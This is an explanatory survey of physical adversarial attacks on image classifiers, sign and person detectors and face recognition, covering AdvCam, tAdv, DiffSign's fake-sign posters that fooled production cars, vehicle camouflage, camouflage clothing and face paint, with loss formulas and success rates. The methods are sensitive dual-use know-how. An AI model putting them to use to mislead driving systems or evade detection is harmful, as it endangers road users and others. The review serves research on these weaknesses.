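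In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), the same three researchers added the goal that the new picture also produce nearly the same late-layer responses as a chosen photo at each position. This preserved the photo's objects and their arrangement, and let the researchers repaint a photo of the Tübingen riverfront in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

Two pictures with similar Gram matrices may still look different to people. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 networks on 5,640 photos that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped" and "woven". The study grouped the photos by the similarity of their Gram matrices. The best grouping gave about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information needed to identify a photo's kind of texture. Some of the shortfall may come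 from the grouping method, but an attacker who matches Gram matrices closely still has to check that the result looks right.

### AdvCam: an attack in a chosen style

AdvCam, the method that Duan and colleagues used for the stained stop sign, combines style transfer with an attack. The attacker marks the region to alter and supplies a style image, such as a photo of rust. The program then looks for the picture x′ with the lowest total loss:

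$$L = (L_s + L_c + L_m) + \lambda\, L_{adv}$$

The terms in brackets control how the picture looks, and the last term measures how badly the attack is doing:

- Style (L_s) is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of x′ and those of the style image, added up over the convolutional layers.
- Content (L_c) is the squared difference between the late-layer responses to x′ and to the original photo. It helps to preserve things like the lettering on a sign, and the attacker can leave it out if the region is plain.
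- Smoothness (L_m) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle.
- The adversarial loss (L_adv) is log p_y for an untargeted attack, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the true label. For a targeted attack it is −log p_t + log p_y, where p_t is the probability of the label that the attacker wants.

If the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 and the attacker's label 0.01, the targeted loss is about 4.5. If the search changes these probabilities to 0.05 and 0.9, the loss falls to about −2.9.

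After each step, the program restores the original pixels outside the marked region. The number λ sets how much weight the program gives to fooling the model relative to making the image look right. λ starts at 1,000 and rises in steps of 1,000 until the attack succeeds or λ reaches 10,000. A photo that is easy to attack therefore stays closer to the chosen style than a difficult one.

Preparing a pattern for print requires one more change. During the search, the program rotates and resizes the picture, shifts its colours to imitate different lighting, and places it on random backgrounds photographed in the real world. The loss becomes:

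$$\min_{x'} \Big( (L_s + L_c + L_m) + \max_{T} \; \lambda\, L_{adv}(o + T(x')) \Big)$$

T is one of these transformations and o is a background. The formula uses the transformation that works worst for the attacker, whereas Athalye and colleagues averaged over many views.

### How well AdvCam works

Duan and colleagues built their attacks with one VGG-19 network and tested them on another that was trained separately. This is easier than attacking an unknown model, because the two networks have the same design and were trained on the same photos.

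The size of the altered region mattered most. Duan and colleagues varied it from 40 by 40 pixels to 120 by 120 on 2,000 ImageNet photos, which is about 3% to 29% of a 224 by 224 photo, the usual input size for VGG-19. Enlarging the region raised the success rate by up to 40 percentage points, while raising λ added up to 20. The researchers chose styles and locations at random, so a careful attacker might do better. The region did not have to be at the centre of the object.

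They also ran a targeted test on 150 photos from five classes, trying for example to get a mailbox labelled "entertainment center". AdvCam succeeded on 122 photos (81%), a norm-bounded attack with a limit of 16 on 132, and an ordinary adversarial patch on 101. AdvCam succeeded less often than the norm-bounded attack, but its changes were large enough that they might still work when photographed. Human raters saw only the successful images, and called most of AdvCam's natural.

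The altered region can even be outside the object. Duan and colleagues changed only the price tag beside a revolver, and the classifier labelled the photo "toilet tissue". When they altered posters on a wall, the classifier labelled the minivan parked in front of it "traffic light".

For the physical tests, the researchers photographed an object with a phone, computed a pattern, printed it on A3 or A4 paper and placed it on or over the object. They then took 20 photos from various angles and distances. A pattern that looked like tree bark made the classifier output "street sign", a Pikachu logo on a jersey made it output "Irish terrier", and stains in three styles on a street sign made it output "barbershop".

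The paper defines a success rate for these tests but doesn't report one. Its photos show that a stain-like pattern can survive printing, but a reader cannot tell whether the attack worked in two of the 20 or in all of them. The raters saw only digital images, so their answers don't cover the prints. The tests used a classifier and a hand-held phone, not a detector in a moving car.

Other researchers have developed attacks that imitate lighting or shadows, and a patch generator whose output resembles graffiti. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) mentions this work, but its own attack places patches along the edges of traffic signs.

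### tAdv: texture from the wrong class

AdvCam's style image only has to look plausible. In tAdv, the texture attack that Bhattad and colleagues published alongside cAdv, the borrowed texture also helps to fool the model, because it comes from a photo of the class that the attacker wants. To get a lighthouse labelled "nautilus", tAdv adds a little of the texture of a nautilus shell. Its loss is:

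$$L = \alpha\, L_{texture}(I_v, I_t) + \beta\, J(F(I_v),\, t)$$

I_v is the victim photo and I_t is the texture source. As in cAdv's formula, F is the victim model, t the target label and J the loss. The weight α is at least 150 and β is at most 0.001. The texture term compares cross-layer Gram matrices, in which each entry pairs a filter in one layer with a filter in the next, after enlarging the smaller map to fit. Bhattad and colleagues found that these matrices gave more natural images than the usual Gram matrices and made the amount of texture easier to control.

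The search has no content term. It starts from the photo instead of random noise and stops after 14 small steps, before the photo begins to look like a painting. The largest change to any colour value still averages about a fifth of the full range, far more than a norm-bounded attack normally allows.

Bhattad and colleagues compared three ways to pick the texture source. A random photo from any class worked, but left obvious marks. A random photo from the target class left fewer. The changes were least visible when the source was the target-class photo most similar to the victim photo, as measured by a network's internal responses. That photo's Gram matrices are already close to the victim's, so the search has less to change. Targeted success on ResNet-50 was slightly lower with this source, at 98.0% compared with 99.7% for either kind of random source.

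The borrowed texture may account for most of tAdv's success. With the texture weight α at 500 and the adversarial term switched off (β = 0), tAdv still produced the target label for 99.6% of photos. With α at 250, it did so for only 25%. The 99.6% figure may be unreliable, because the published results for β = 0 and β = 0.0001 are identical to two decimal places at three of the four texture weights. Such a small β may have no effect, or someone may have copied a row by mistake.

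An earlier result makes the high figure believable. Gatys and his co-authors trained a simple classifier using only the Gram matrices from VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct label was among its top five guesses for 87.7% of photos, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Gram matrices evidently contain most of the information the network uses to recognise an object, so changing them can change the label.

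tAdv also succeeded on at least 99.5% of photos when built on DenseNet-121 or VGG-19, but it needs the victim's gradients to do this. On models it was not built for, it produced the target label for between 20% and 35% of photos. Bhattad and colleagues tested it only on digital images.

### Describing the disguise in words

With style transfer, the attacker needs a suitable style image and a good balance of weights. With a text-to-image generator, the attacker can describe a disguise in words, because the generator has already learned from a huge number of pictures what ordinary things look like. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, to make adversarial patches. The text prompt kept the patches looking natural, and without it they could fool detectors equally well only by losing that natural look.

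The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several variations on this approach. Some attackers adjust the latent, the generator's compressed version of the picture, to mislead the detector. Others start from an existing picture so that the patch keeps that picture's style.

An attacker may not need to search at all. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato and colleagues (2024) prompted an image generator for stop signs without some of the features that people rely on, which *MAGIC* (2024) describes as shape, colour, text or pattern. Vision models often still detected a stop sign, and a Tesla Model 3 detected 73% of the printed images it was shown as stop signs. Sato and colleagues called this the Natural Denoising Diffusion (NDD) attack.

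### DiffSign: a sign that only the car sees

A driver still recognises AdvCam's stained stop sign, and the attack succeeds if the model misses it. DiffSign instead produces a design that a traffic-sign detector reports as a particular sign but that people take for graffiti or an advertisement. AdvCam's tree bark, which a model labelled "street sign", was an early example of this.

In this reversed attack, the attacker doesn't have to touch a real sign, since the design can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The danger also differs, because a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car brake in front of other traffic, whereas a missed stop sign may send it into a junction. The design has to look like something that belongs by a road without looking like the sign, but it doesn't have to resemble any original.

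Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, introduced DiffSign in November 2025. It works like this:

1. The attacker writes a prompt that describes the target sign, but replaces the features that people use to recognise it. For a stop sign, "with a ghost paint on it" might replace the word "STOP".
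2. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture that fits the prompt.
3. If the detector finds the target sign in the picture, the program crops out that object. Otherwise it keeps the whole picture. Without cropping, the search tends to produce small signs in the background.
4. The program transforms the result to imitate different viewing angles and pastes it into a real road scene.
5. It computes a loss and follows the gradient back to the starting noise and to some of the numbers that guide the generator. It then makes a new picture and repeats the process.

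The loss has two parts, L = L_s + λL_d. The detection loss L_d uses the k candidate boxes that overlap most with the pasted design:

$$L_d = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{c} \max(0,\; \tau - c)^2$$

Here c is the detector's confidence that a box contains the target sign, and τ is the confidence at which it reports a sign. If τ is 0.5 and three boxes have confidences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the loss is (0.09 + 0.01 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. A box that has passed the threshold adds nothing to the loss, so the search can reduce it only by raising the confidence of the other boxes.

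The similarity loss L_s preserves the disguise. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to compare each picture with only the part of the prompt that describes the disguise, such as the ghost. Pictures that match poorly are penalised.

Ma and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each did. The success rate on stop signs fell to 0.9% without the detection loss. Without the similarity loss, it was 88.6%, slightly higher than for the full method, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the design. The similarity loss therefore slightly weakens the attack but makes people less likely to take the design for a stop sign.

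The generator also has to be able to draw the target sign. Stable Diffusion's training data includes many stop signs but apparently few Chinese speed-limit signs, and the basic method succeeded on only 14.6% of test images for the speed-limit signs. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the method started from a picture of the real sign and edited it through the prompt, for example by replacing the number with a robot.

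### How often DiffSign works

Ma and colleagues made designs for six signs: stop, no entry, children crossing, and speed limits of 5, 40 and 60 km/h. Most of their tests used the stop sign and the 5 km/h limit. They printed the designs as posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. They measured success as the share of video frames in which the detector reported the chosen sign. This averaged 83.3% with YOLOv5, the detector they had used to build the designs. The 5 km/h design worked in at least 96.6% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The stop-sign design worked in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night.

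They also compared attacks in a simulation, pasting stop-sign designs into 1,000 scenes at random sizes and angles. SIB, a 2019 attack, adjusts individual pixels. Its creators supplied the designs, which they had built on YOLOv3. Ma and colleagues built the NDD and DiffSign designs on YOLOv5. The last column is an average over eight detectors, including four not listed here.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | DETR | Average |
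| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIB | 98.6% | 0.5% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 17.0% |
| NDD, without the word "STOP" | 1.8% | 8.3% | 36.5% | 11.9% | 15.3% |
| NDD, with the word "STOP" | 31.0% | 39.9% | 71.7% | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| DiffSign | 92.8% | 82.2% | 99.9% | 42.0% | 82.7% |

SIB hardly works on detectors other than the one it was built for, while DiffSign works better on several other detectors than on its own. NDD works much better when the word "STOP" is visible, but people then tend to recognise a stop sign, which defeats the attack's purpose. In a survey, about a fifth of participants took DiffSign's designs for the real sign.

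These rates depend heavily on the test conditions. DETR detected DiffSign's stop sign in only 42% of simulated scenes, but in 99% of frames filmed outdoors on a sunny day from straight ahead. Some detectors also did worse from farther away. In the same outdoor test, YOLOv4 detected the design in every frame within 5 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres.

Ma and colleagues then tested the attack on two production cars, whose brands they withheld. They drove each car past a design ten times per set-up, with the design either straight ahead or to one side, while a passenger watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, because some commercial systems keep showing a sign after the car has passed it. A 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. This is stronger evidence of transfer than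 the tests on public detectors, because the attack was made without access to the cars' software.

A car that shows a sign on its display may not brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a driving simulator, with the stop-sign design. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with SIB or NDD. They attribute the difference mainly to detection range. Outdoors, YOLOv3 detected DiffSign from as far as 30 metres but SIB only from about 15, and in the simulator the car detected SIB too late to react.

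## How is a pattern designed to hide a whole vehicle, a person or a face?

Cameras can photograph a car from any side, such as a door from the roadside or the roof from a drone, whereas a stain on a stop sign only has to work from the front. The light also changes, and depending on the distance, the same paint may fill half the picture or only a few dozen pixels. Patterns for clothes are even harder to design because fabric folds and stretches when the wearer moves. Attackers therefore usually design a pattern for the whole surface and test it on thousands of simulated views before printing it.

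### From a flat picture to a 3D object

Most methods begin with a mesh, a 3D model of the object made of small triangles. A flat picture called the texture map stores the colours of the object's surface. A program called a renderer wraps the map around the mesh and computes the image a camera would capture.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, used this pipeline to hide a car. They write the picture that the detector receives as:

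$$I_{adv} = m \odot R(\theta_p,\, \theta_l,\, M,\, T) + (1 - m) \odot I$$

R is the renderer, M is the mesh, and T is the texture map, the only term in the formula that the attacker can change. θ_p is the car's position relative to the camera, and θ_l is the lighting. The mask m is 1 for pixels that show the car and 0 for the rest, so the formula pastes the rendered car into an existing scene I.

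To improve T step by step, the attacker needs a gradient that runs from the detector's output back through the renderer to each point on the map. An ordinary renderer blocks this gradient because a pixel at the edge of the roof shows either car or sky, and a tiny movement switches it abruptly between the two. Liu and colleagues use a differentiable renderer, which replaces the switch with a gradual blend. Where a pixel falls between points on the texture map, the renderer mixes their colours. If one point supplies 70% of a pixel's colour, it also receives 70% of that pixel's gradient.

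The scenes came from CARLA, a free driving simulator. Liu and colleagues used 60 places to design the pattern and another 20 to test it, each at noon and at dawn or dusk, in sun and under cloud. The camera stood 5 to 40 metres away, at angles from level with the car to 50° above it, and moved around it in steps of 10°. They searched for one pattern that works on average across all these views, as Athalye and colleagues did for their 3D-printed turtle.

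Combining the terms that different methods use gives this objective:

$$\min_T \;\; \mathbb{E}_{v,\,l,\,b}\big[L_{det}\big] + \lambda_s L_{smooth}(T) + \lambda_p L_{print}(T) + \lambda_n L_{nat}(T)$$

E is the average over views v, lighting l and backgrounds b, and each λ sets the weight of a term. Few methods use all four terms.

The detection loss, L_det, is high when the detector still finds the object. Detectors often draw several boxes around one object, so the attacker has to choose which boxes to penalise. Attackers usually choose by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 square units that share 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or about 0.33. Liu and colleagues penalise every box whose IoU with the car's true box is above 0.3, whatever label the detector gives it, and penalise the most confident boxes most heavily.

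The smoothness term is like AdvCam's, but applies to the texture map:

$$L_{smooth} = \sum_{p} \sqrt{d_p^2 + r_p^2}$$

For each point p on the map, d_p is the colour difference from the neighbour below and r_p is the difference from the neighbour beside it. A point with differences of 30 and 40 adds 50 to the total. The term makes patterns look less noisy and also makes them stronger, because fine speckle blurs away with distance. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the success rate in the simulator fell from 82% to 68% on convolutional detectors that they had not used to build the pattern.

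The print term keeps each colour close to one that the printer can produce. Eykholt and colleagues used such a term for their stop-sign stickers. Other attackers instead measure how a fabric or film changes each colour and correct for the change.

The naturalness term, L_nat, varies most. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) designs clothing to hide people from drones, and its naturalness term has two parts. One penalises colours far from a military palette, such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. The other pushes the contrast within small areas of the pattern towards a chosen level, so that the result is neither flat nor too busy. Many attackers use no such term and instead search only among patterns that already look ordinary.

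During a 3D search, the detector's gradient reaches only the parts of the car that are visible in the current view, but the smoothness term acts on the whole texture map. A pattern on the left door therefore fades while the camera is on the right. Liu and colleagues prevent this by blocking all changes to hidden parts. Without this step, success on the same convolutional detectors fell from 82% to 74%. They also blank out random blocks of the texture during the search, so that the attack doesn't depend on one small area that a pedestrian or another car might cover.

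### Vehicles: from mosaics to edited photos

CAMOU, a 2019 method by Yang Zhang and colleagues, used a simulator that could render a painted car but could not supply a gradient for improving the paint. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to approximate the simulator and the detector together. They alternated between improving this network and using its gradient to improve the paint. The resulting patterns were abstract and easy to see.

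Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, wanted a pattern that looked less suspicious and also transferred better. Their method, DAS, starts from the observation that different models tend to rely on the same parts of a picture. An attention map shows how much each part contributes to a model's answer. On this map, DAS finds the connected "hot" regions and tries to shrink and cool them:

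$$L_d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \frac{G_k}{N - N_k}$$

The map has N pixels and K hot regions. Region k has N_k pixels and a total attention of G_k. For example, if a map of 100 pixels has one hot region of 20 pixels with a total attention of 16, the loss is 16/(100 − 20), or 0.2. If the region shrinks to 10 pixels with a total attention of 5, the loss falls to 5/(100 − 10), or about 0.06.

To make its pattern look natural, DAS starts with an ordinary picture that someone might put on a car, such as a smiley-face sticker. It penalises changes to this picture, and counts changes along its outlines nine times as heavily as changes elsewhere, because people recognise things largely by shape.

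Wang, Liu and colleagues printed the result, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photos. Four classifiers that they had not used to build the attack labelled the plain toy car correctly in 40% to 58% of photos, and the camouflaged one in 28% to 34%. The attack clearly had an effect, but the classifiers often failed on the plain car too. Among detectors, precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 68% to 44% for Faster R-CNN, but only from 100% to 92% for YOLOv5.

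#### Repainting a vehicle inside a real photo

Simulators contain a limited set of cars and streets. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, work on real photos instead. Their method, published in March 2026, repaints the vehicle with an image generator and leaves the rest of the photo as it was. There are two ways to choose the new appearance:

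- The image-level strategy copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings, as a chameleon might. It suits a parked vehicle, but a moving one would need new paint at every stop.
- The scene-level strategy picks something common in that type of scene. Boats on a lake take on the look of water, and cars in a car park take on the look of trees. The same paint should then work anywhere in similar scenes.

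The generator is Stable Diffusion, steered by a ControlNet, an added network that lets a user control a generated picture with extra inputs. Here the inputs include the vehicle's outline, its lightness channel and the region whose style it should copy. Fang and colleagues train the ControlNet in two stages. The first teaches it to disguise vehicles without any reference to a detector:

$$L_i = L_{struct} + \alpha L_s + \beta L_b$$

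The structure loss L_struct compares the lightness of the new vehicle with that of the original, pixel by pixel. The edges of doors and windows show up as differences in lightness, so the car keeps its shape while its colours change. Without this loss, the vehicles came out badly distorted. The style loss L_s compares a network's average internal responses to the vehicle and to the reference region, so the two can differ in shape and position. The background loss L_b, used only in the image-level strategy, makes the generator reproduce the surroundings too, which helps it match the vehicle to them.

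The second stage adds two terms:

$$L_a = L_i + \lambda L_{adv} + \gamma L_c$$

L_adv is low when the detector classifies the vehicle as background. The search could lower L_adv by shifting to odd colours that barely raise the style loss, so L_c penalises any departure from the colours produced by the first stage.

Fang and colleagues also tried training everything at once, but the disguises were worse. Early in training, the generator often fails to draw a vehicle in the right place. The detector then finds nothing, so the attack appears to succeed although there is no vehicle to hide.

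The table shows AP50, which combines how many vehicles a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. A box counts as right if its IoU is at least 0.5. Lower scores mean a stronger attack. COCO contains everyday photos, and LINZ aerial photos from New Zealand. The AdvCam column gives the better of its two results.

| Photos and detector | Unaltered | AdvCam | Image-level | Scene-level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
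| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6% | 64.7% | 15.0% | 16.6% |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4% | 68.3% | 19.2% | 12.5% |
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | 88.6% | 18.3% | 27.5% |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8% | 80.8% | 13.7% | 11.1% |

The comparison puts AdvCam at a disadvantage because Duan and colleagues designed it for classifiers and it accepts only a square sample of the style. AdvCam also needs a new search for each photo, which takes about 22 seconds, while the trained ControlNet produces a disguised vehicle in 7 or 8 seconds.

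The disguises transferred well to detectors not used in training, where AP50 was between 11% and 40%. Fang and colleagues also asked multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, whether the photo contained a vehicle. The models' accuracy fell from 87.5% to about 32% on COCO and from 96.3% to about 11% on the aerial photos.

Part of the effect is ordinary camouflage, like an animal's. The first stage alone, which doesn't attack any detector, lowered Faster R-CNN's score on COCO from 85.6% to about 66%. On the aerial photos, it lowered scores to between 53% and 92%, depending on the detector and strategy. The second stage caused most of the drop in scores, but a car that looks like trees from above may also be hard for a person to find. Fang and colleagues asked people only about the disguise's style and naturalness, not whether they could spot the vehicle, so some of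 these pictures may not be adversarial examples in the strict sense.

To test whether scene-level paint works in more than one place, the researchers pasted two disguised vehicles from each type of scene into five new backgrounds, with different weather and seasons. AP50 was 99.5% for the ordinary vehicles and 38.2% for the disguised ones. The disguise still worked, though less well than in the original photos.

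In a small physical test, Fang and colleagues projected the disguises onto 3D-printed model vehicles 18 cm long in a nearly dark room and photographed them with a phone placed close to the projector. All 15 images counted as successes, but a detection counted only if the detector was more than 94.8% confident in the aerial scenes, or more than 80.6% in the others. Those thresholds gave the best results on ordinary photos. Some disguised vehicles still had confidence scores of up to about 50% or 70%, so a system with a lower threshold might report them.

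The method also does not solve the problem of viewing angle. It edits one photo at a time without a 3D model, so nothing makes the left side of a car match the right. The lightness channel mixes the car's shape, shadows and paint, which a painter would need to separate.

#### A wrapped model car

The pattern that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026 covers every side. They mainly wanted it to transfer to unseen models, so they built it against four detectors at once. They chose the four by comparing gradients, because a second detector adds little if it would change the texture in nearly the same way as the first. A pattern built on two closely related detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, did far worse on unseen models than patterns built on dissimilar pairs. Adding a third detector and then a fourth helped each time, but a fifth added almost nothing.

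Dissimilar detectors can pull the same part of the texture in opposite directions, so simply adding their gradients would cancel much of the effect. Liu and colleagues divide the texture into squares of 16 by 16 points. Within each square, they adjust the gradients to be equally long and perpendicular to one another, so that they can't cancel when added. They then give more weight to the detectors that the pattern has not yet fooled.

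For the physical test, Liu and colleagues covered a 1:18 scale model car with printed matte film and photographed it from various angles and distances. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below 50%. This happened in 65.7% of cases for the four detectors used to design the pattern, 72.8% for other convolutional detectors and 70.6% for other transformers. The rates were 9 to 11 percentage points higher in the CARLA simulator, which they attribute mainly to differences between the simulated scenes and the real test site.

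The attack did worse on the models it was built for, which is unusual. This may be because the selection method was designed to pick detectors that are hard to fool together. The same order appeared in the simulator. Side views were the most difficult for all the attacks compared, but this one lost the least effectiveness there. Liu and colleagues designed the paint for an SUV, but it also worked in simulation on a sports car and a minibus.

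Their objective has no naturalness term, so the pattern can look strange on a car. It is smooth because cameras capture smooth patterns more accurately.

### Clothes that already look like camouflage

Military-style camouflage is a common print on ordinary clothes, so a new camouflage pattern need not look odd. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, relied on this instead of using a naturalness term. Their method, AdvCaT, is restricted to patches of a few fixed colours and searches for an arrangement that hides the wearer from person detectors.

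The arrangement depends on a set of movable points, each belonging to one colour. In an ordinary Voronoi diagram, every position takes the colour of the nearest point, which divides the cloth into cells with straight edges. Moving a point a little would change a few positions abruptly and leave the others as they were, so there would be no useful gradient. AdvCaT makes the choice gradual. At each position x, every colour k gets a weight w_k that grows as x gets closer to that colour's points, and the weights become probabilities:

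$$p_k = \frac{w_k}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If green, brown and black have weights of 6, 3 and 1 at some position, their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Printing a 60:30:10 mixture would give a muddy colour not found in camouflage, so the program has to pick one. It adds a random number g_k to the logarithm of each probability and takes the colour with the highest total. The logarithms are about −0.5, −1.2 and −2.3. With random numbers of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4, the totals are −0.3, 0.3 and −1.9, so the position becomes brown. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each colour is chosen with exactly its own probability.

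Taking the highest total is again an abrupt choice, so during the search the program uses the Gumbel-softmax, a close approximation that gives nearly all the weight to the highest total but still has a gradient. The search can move the points and adjust part of the random numbers. A separate term pushes points of the same colour apart so that the patches don't become too small.

Cloth that bends needs its own simulation. On a flat texture map, the edges of a shirt's front and back pieces may lie far apart even though they are sewn together. Stretching this map directly could move parts of the back onto the sleeves. Hu, Chu and colleagues made a second map in which points that are neighbours on the shirt stay neighbours. They applied the stretching there, then looked up the colours on the original map, which has the right proportions for printing. They also bent the 3D model itself.

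These steps made a large difference when three people wore T-shirts and trousers, tailored from the printed fabric, in front of a camera. Faster R-CNN, the detector used to design the pattern, missed the wearer 85.9% of the time, compared with 19.3% for a pattern designed without the simulated bending and 0% for random camouflage. The success rate stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 metres. In digital tests, the pattern also worked against Mask R-CNN, a closely related detector, in 92.2% of cases, but against YOLOv3 in only 23.3%.

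Success rates for clothing depend on what counts as a miss. Papers often count a person as missed if no box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the person. If a detector finds someone but draws a box three times as tall as they are, this counts as a miss because the IoU is at most a third. Hu, Chu and colleagues tested the effect of lowering the threshold. AdvTexture, an earlier and much more garish pattern, had a success rate of 99.98% at a threshold of 0.5, 21.7% at 0.1 and 1.4% at 0.01. AdvCaT's rate fell only from 99.5% to 95.2%.

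#### AdvTiles

In AdvCaT, a few points determine the shape of each patch, so the search cannot refine a small detail without changing the area around it. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the camouflage from 76 square tiles, each 64 pixels wide and containing patches of camouflage colours. The search can move and resize the patches within a tile, make their outlines more or less wavy, and sharpen or soften their edges.

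The search also chooses a tile for each position on a grid. Each position has a score for every tile, and a variant of the Gumbel-softmax picks one. This variant places a single whole tile in the picture but computes the gradient as if the choice had been gradual. Three further terms keep the result looking like one piece of cloth by favouring neighbouring tiles whose edges match, penalising colour jumps at the seams, and discouraging the use of the same few tiles everywhere.

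The simulated person is built from many small, soft-edged blobs using a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, which can closely reproduce a real person's appearance. Wang, Long and colleagues placed this figure in street scenes in sun and rain, at dusk and at night.

The reported average success rate is 86.2% across several detectors. YOLOv5 missed 97.5% of people wearing AdvTiles, 73.6% of those wearing AdvCaT and 12.8% of those wearing random camouflage. The next table gives simulated results by distance.

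| Clothing | 3 m | 6 m | 9 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| AdvCaT | 65.2% | 42.0% | 29.1% |
| AdvTiles | 95.9% | 93.0% | 60.8% |

At 9 metres, the detector missed nearly a third of people in random camouflage, so about half of AdvTiles' success at that distance would have occurred without any attack. AdvCaT did no better than random camouflage at the same distance. From the side, the detector missed 49% of people even in random camouflage, compared with 96% in AdvTiles. In tests with real clothes, AdvTiles succeeded more than 90% of the time from most angles, while AdvCaT's success rate varied sharply as the wearer turned.

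How well AdvTiles works still depends on the detector it was built for. A pattern made for YOLOv8 hid people from FCOS in 97.2% of cases, from YOLOv5 in 75.8% and from YOLO26 in 63.2%.

Rankings between papers are unreliable. AdvCaT succeeded in 99.2% of Hu, Chu and colleagues' digital tests on Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.1, but in only 3.6% when Yan and colleagues compared it with their own method, VFACamou, on the same detector at the same threshold. Yan and colleagues used different body models and a wide range of poses, and they may also have tuned VFACamou more carefully than its rivals. VFACamou reached 93.0% in that comparison but only 59.0% without training on people of different sizes in the picture, so a rival that nobody had prepared for these conditions could easily have failed.

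### A dog on a T-shirt

A shirt can also carry a picture. In *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) generated theirs with a GAN, an older kind of image generator that turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. The GAN was trained on real photos, and the attacker searches for the z whose picture best hides the wearer. The result might be a slightly odd dog, which Hu, Kung and colleagues printed 40 cm by 30 cm on the chest of a T-shirt.

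The generator learned to make pictures from lists of numbers mostly between −3 and 3, and its pictures become stranger as the numbers move further from zero. After each step, the program therefore cuts any number outside the range −τ to τ back to the nearest limit. A small τ keeps the dog realistic but restricts the attack's search. The default was 50, far outside the range the generator learned from, so it restricts the search very little.

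Hu, Kung and colleagues measured mean average precision, defined so that a detector scores 100% when nobody wears a patch. A dog patch designed to fool the small detector YOLOv4-tiny cut that detector's score to 8.7%, compared with 3.3% for a garish patch from 2019 and 64.7% for a plain grey rectangle. On Faster R-CNN, the garish patch cut the score to 39.4%, but the same dog patch cut it only to 60.0%. The grey rectangle cut it to 61.5%, so the dog patch hid people from that detector mainly by covering part of their clothes.

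A single picture on the chest also stops working when the wearer turns around. In the AdvTiles comparison, repeating the picture all over the shirt raised the success rate on YOLOv5 from 37.7% to 66.7%. But Hu, Chu and colleagues point out that a shirt covered in dog heads doesn't look normal, unlike a shirt with one dog.

### Face paint

Unlike a detector, a face recognition model turns each face into a vector (a list of numbers) and compares two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity is above a threshold, the system reports that both photos show the same person. To avoid recognition, the attacker has to push the similarity between the painted face and a photo of the same face unpainted below the threshold.

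Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (March 2026) looked for patterns that anyone could paint on. Their study shares the title *Adversarial Camouflage* with the AdvCam paper but is unrelated to it. They allowed only stripes and chevrons, described by a width, an angle and a few colours. No stripe could be narrower than a sixteenth of the picture, because thin stripes are hard to paint. The program lays the pattern over the skin in many photos at 40% opacity and adjusts the width, angle and colours to lower the similarity. One pattern has to work for every face, so a user doesn't need a computer or a photo of themselves.

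Borsukiewicz and colleagues then tested the most promising patterns in a more realistic simulation, using GPT-5.2, through ChatGPT, to paint them onto 92 photos of 32 people. Finally, they painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photos of them, in five poses and at two distances. Painting took 5 to 10 minutes per pattern.

The table shows how often ten recognition models correctly matched photos of the same person, on average.

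| Pattern | Painted by GPT-5.2 | Painted on real faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 99% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Best stripes in a restricted palette | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Best chevrons in any colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |

Most of the effect disappeared on real people. The best pattern had defeated the models in nearly three-quarters of simulated comparisons, but in only a fifth of real ones. The paint lowered the similarity scores, but often not far enough to cross the threshold. The volunteers' photos were sharp, evenly lit and taken on the same day, and the models had only 20 people to tell apart. The paint might work better against blurred street footage or a database of millions. Several volunteers said they could not unlock their phones with the paint on, which would fit with phones using a strict threshold, but nobody measured this systematically.

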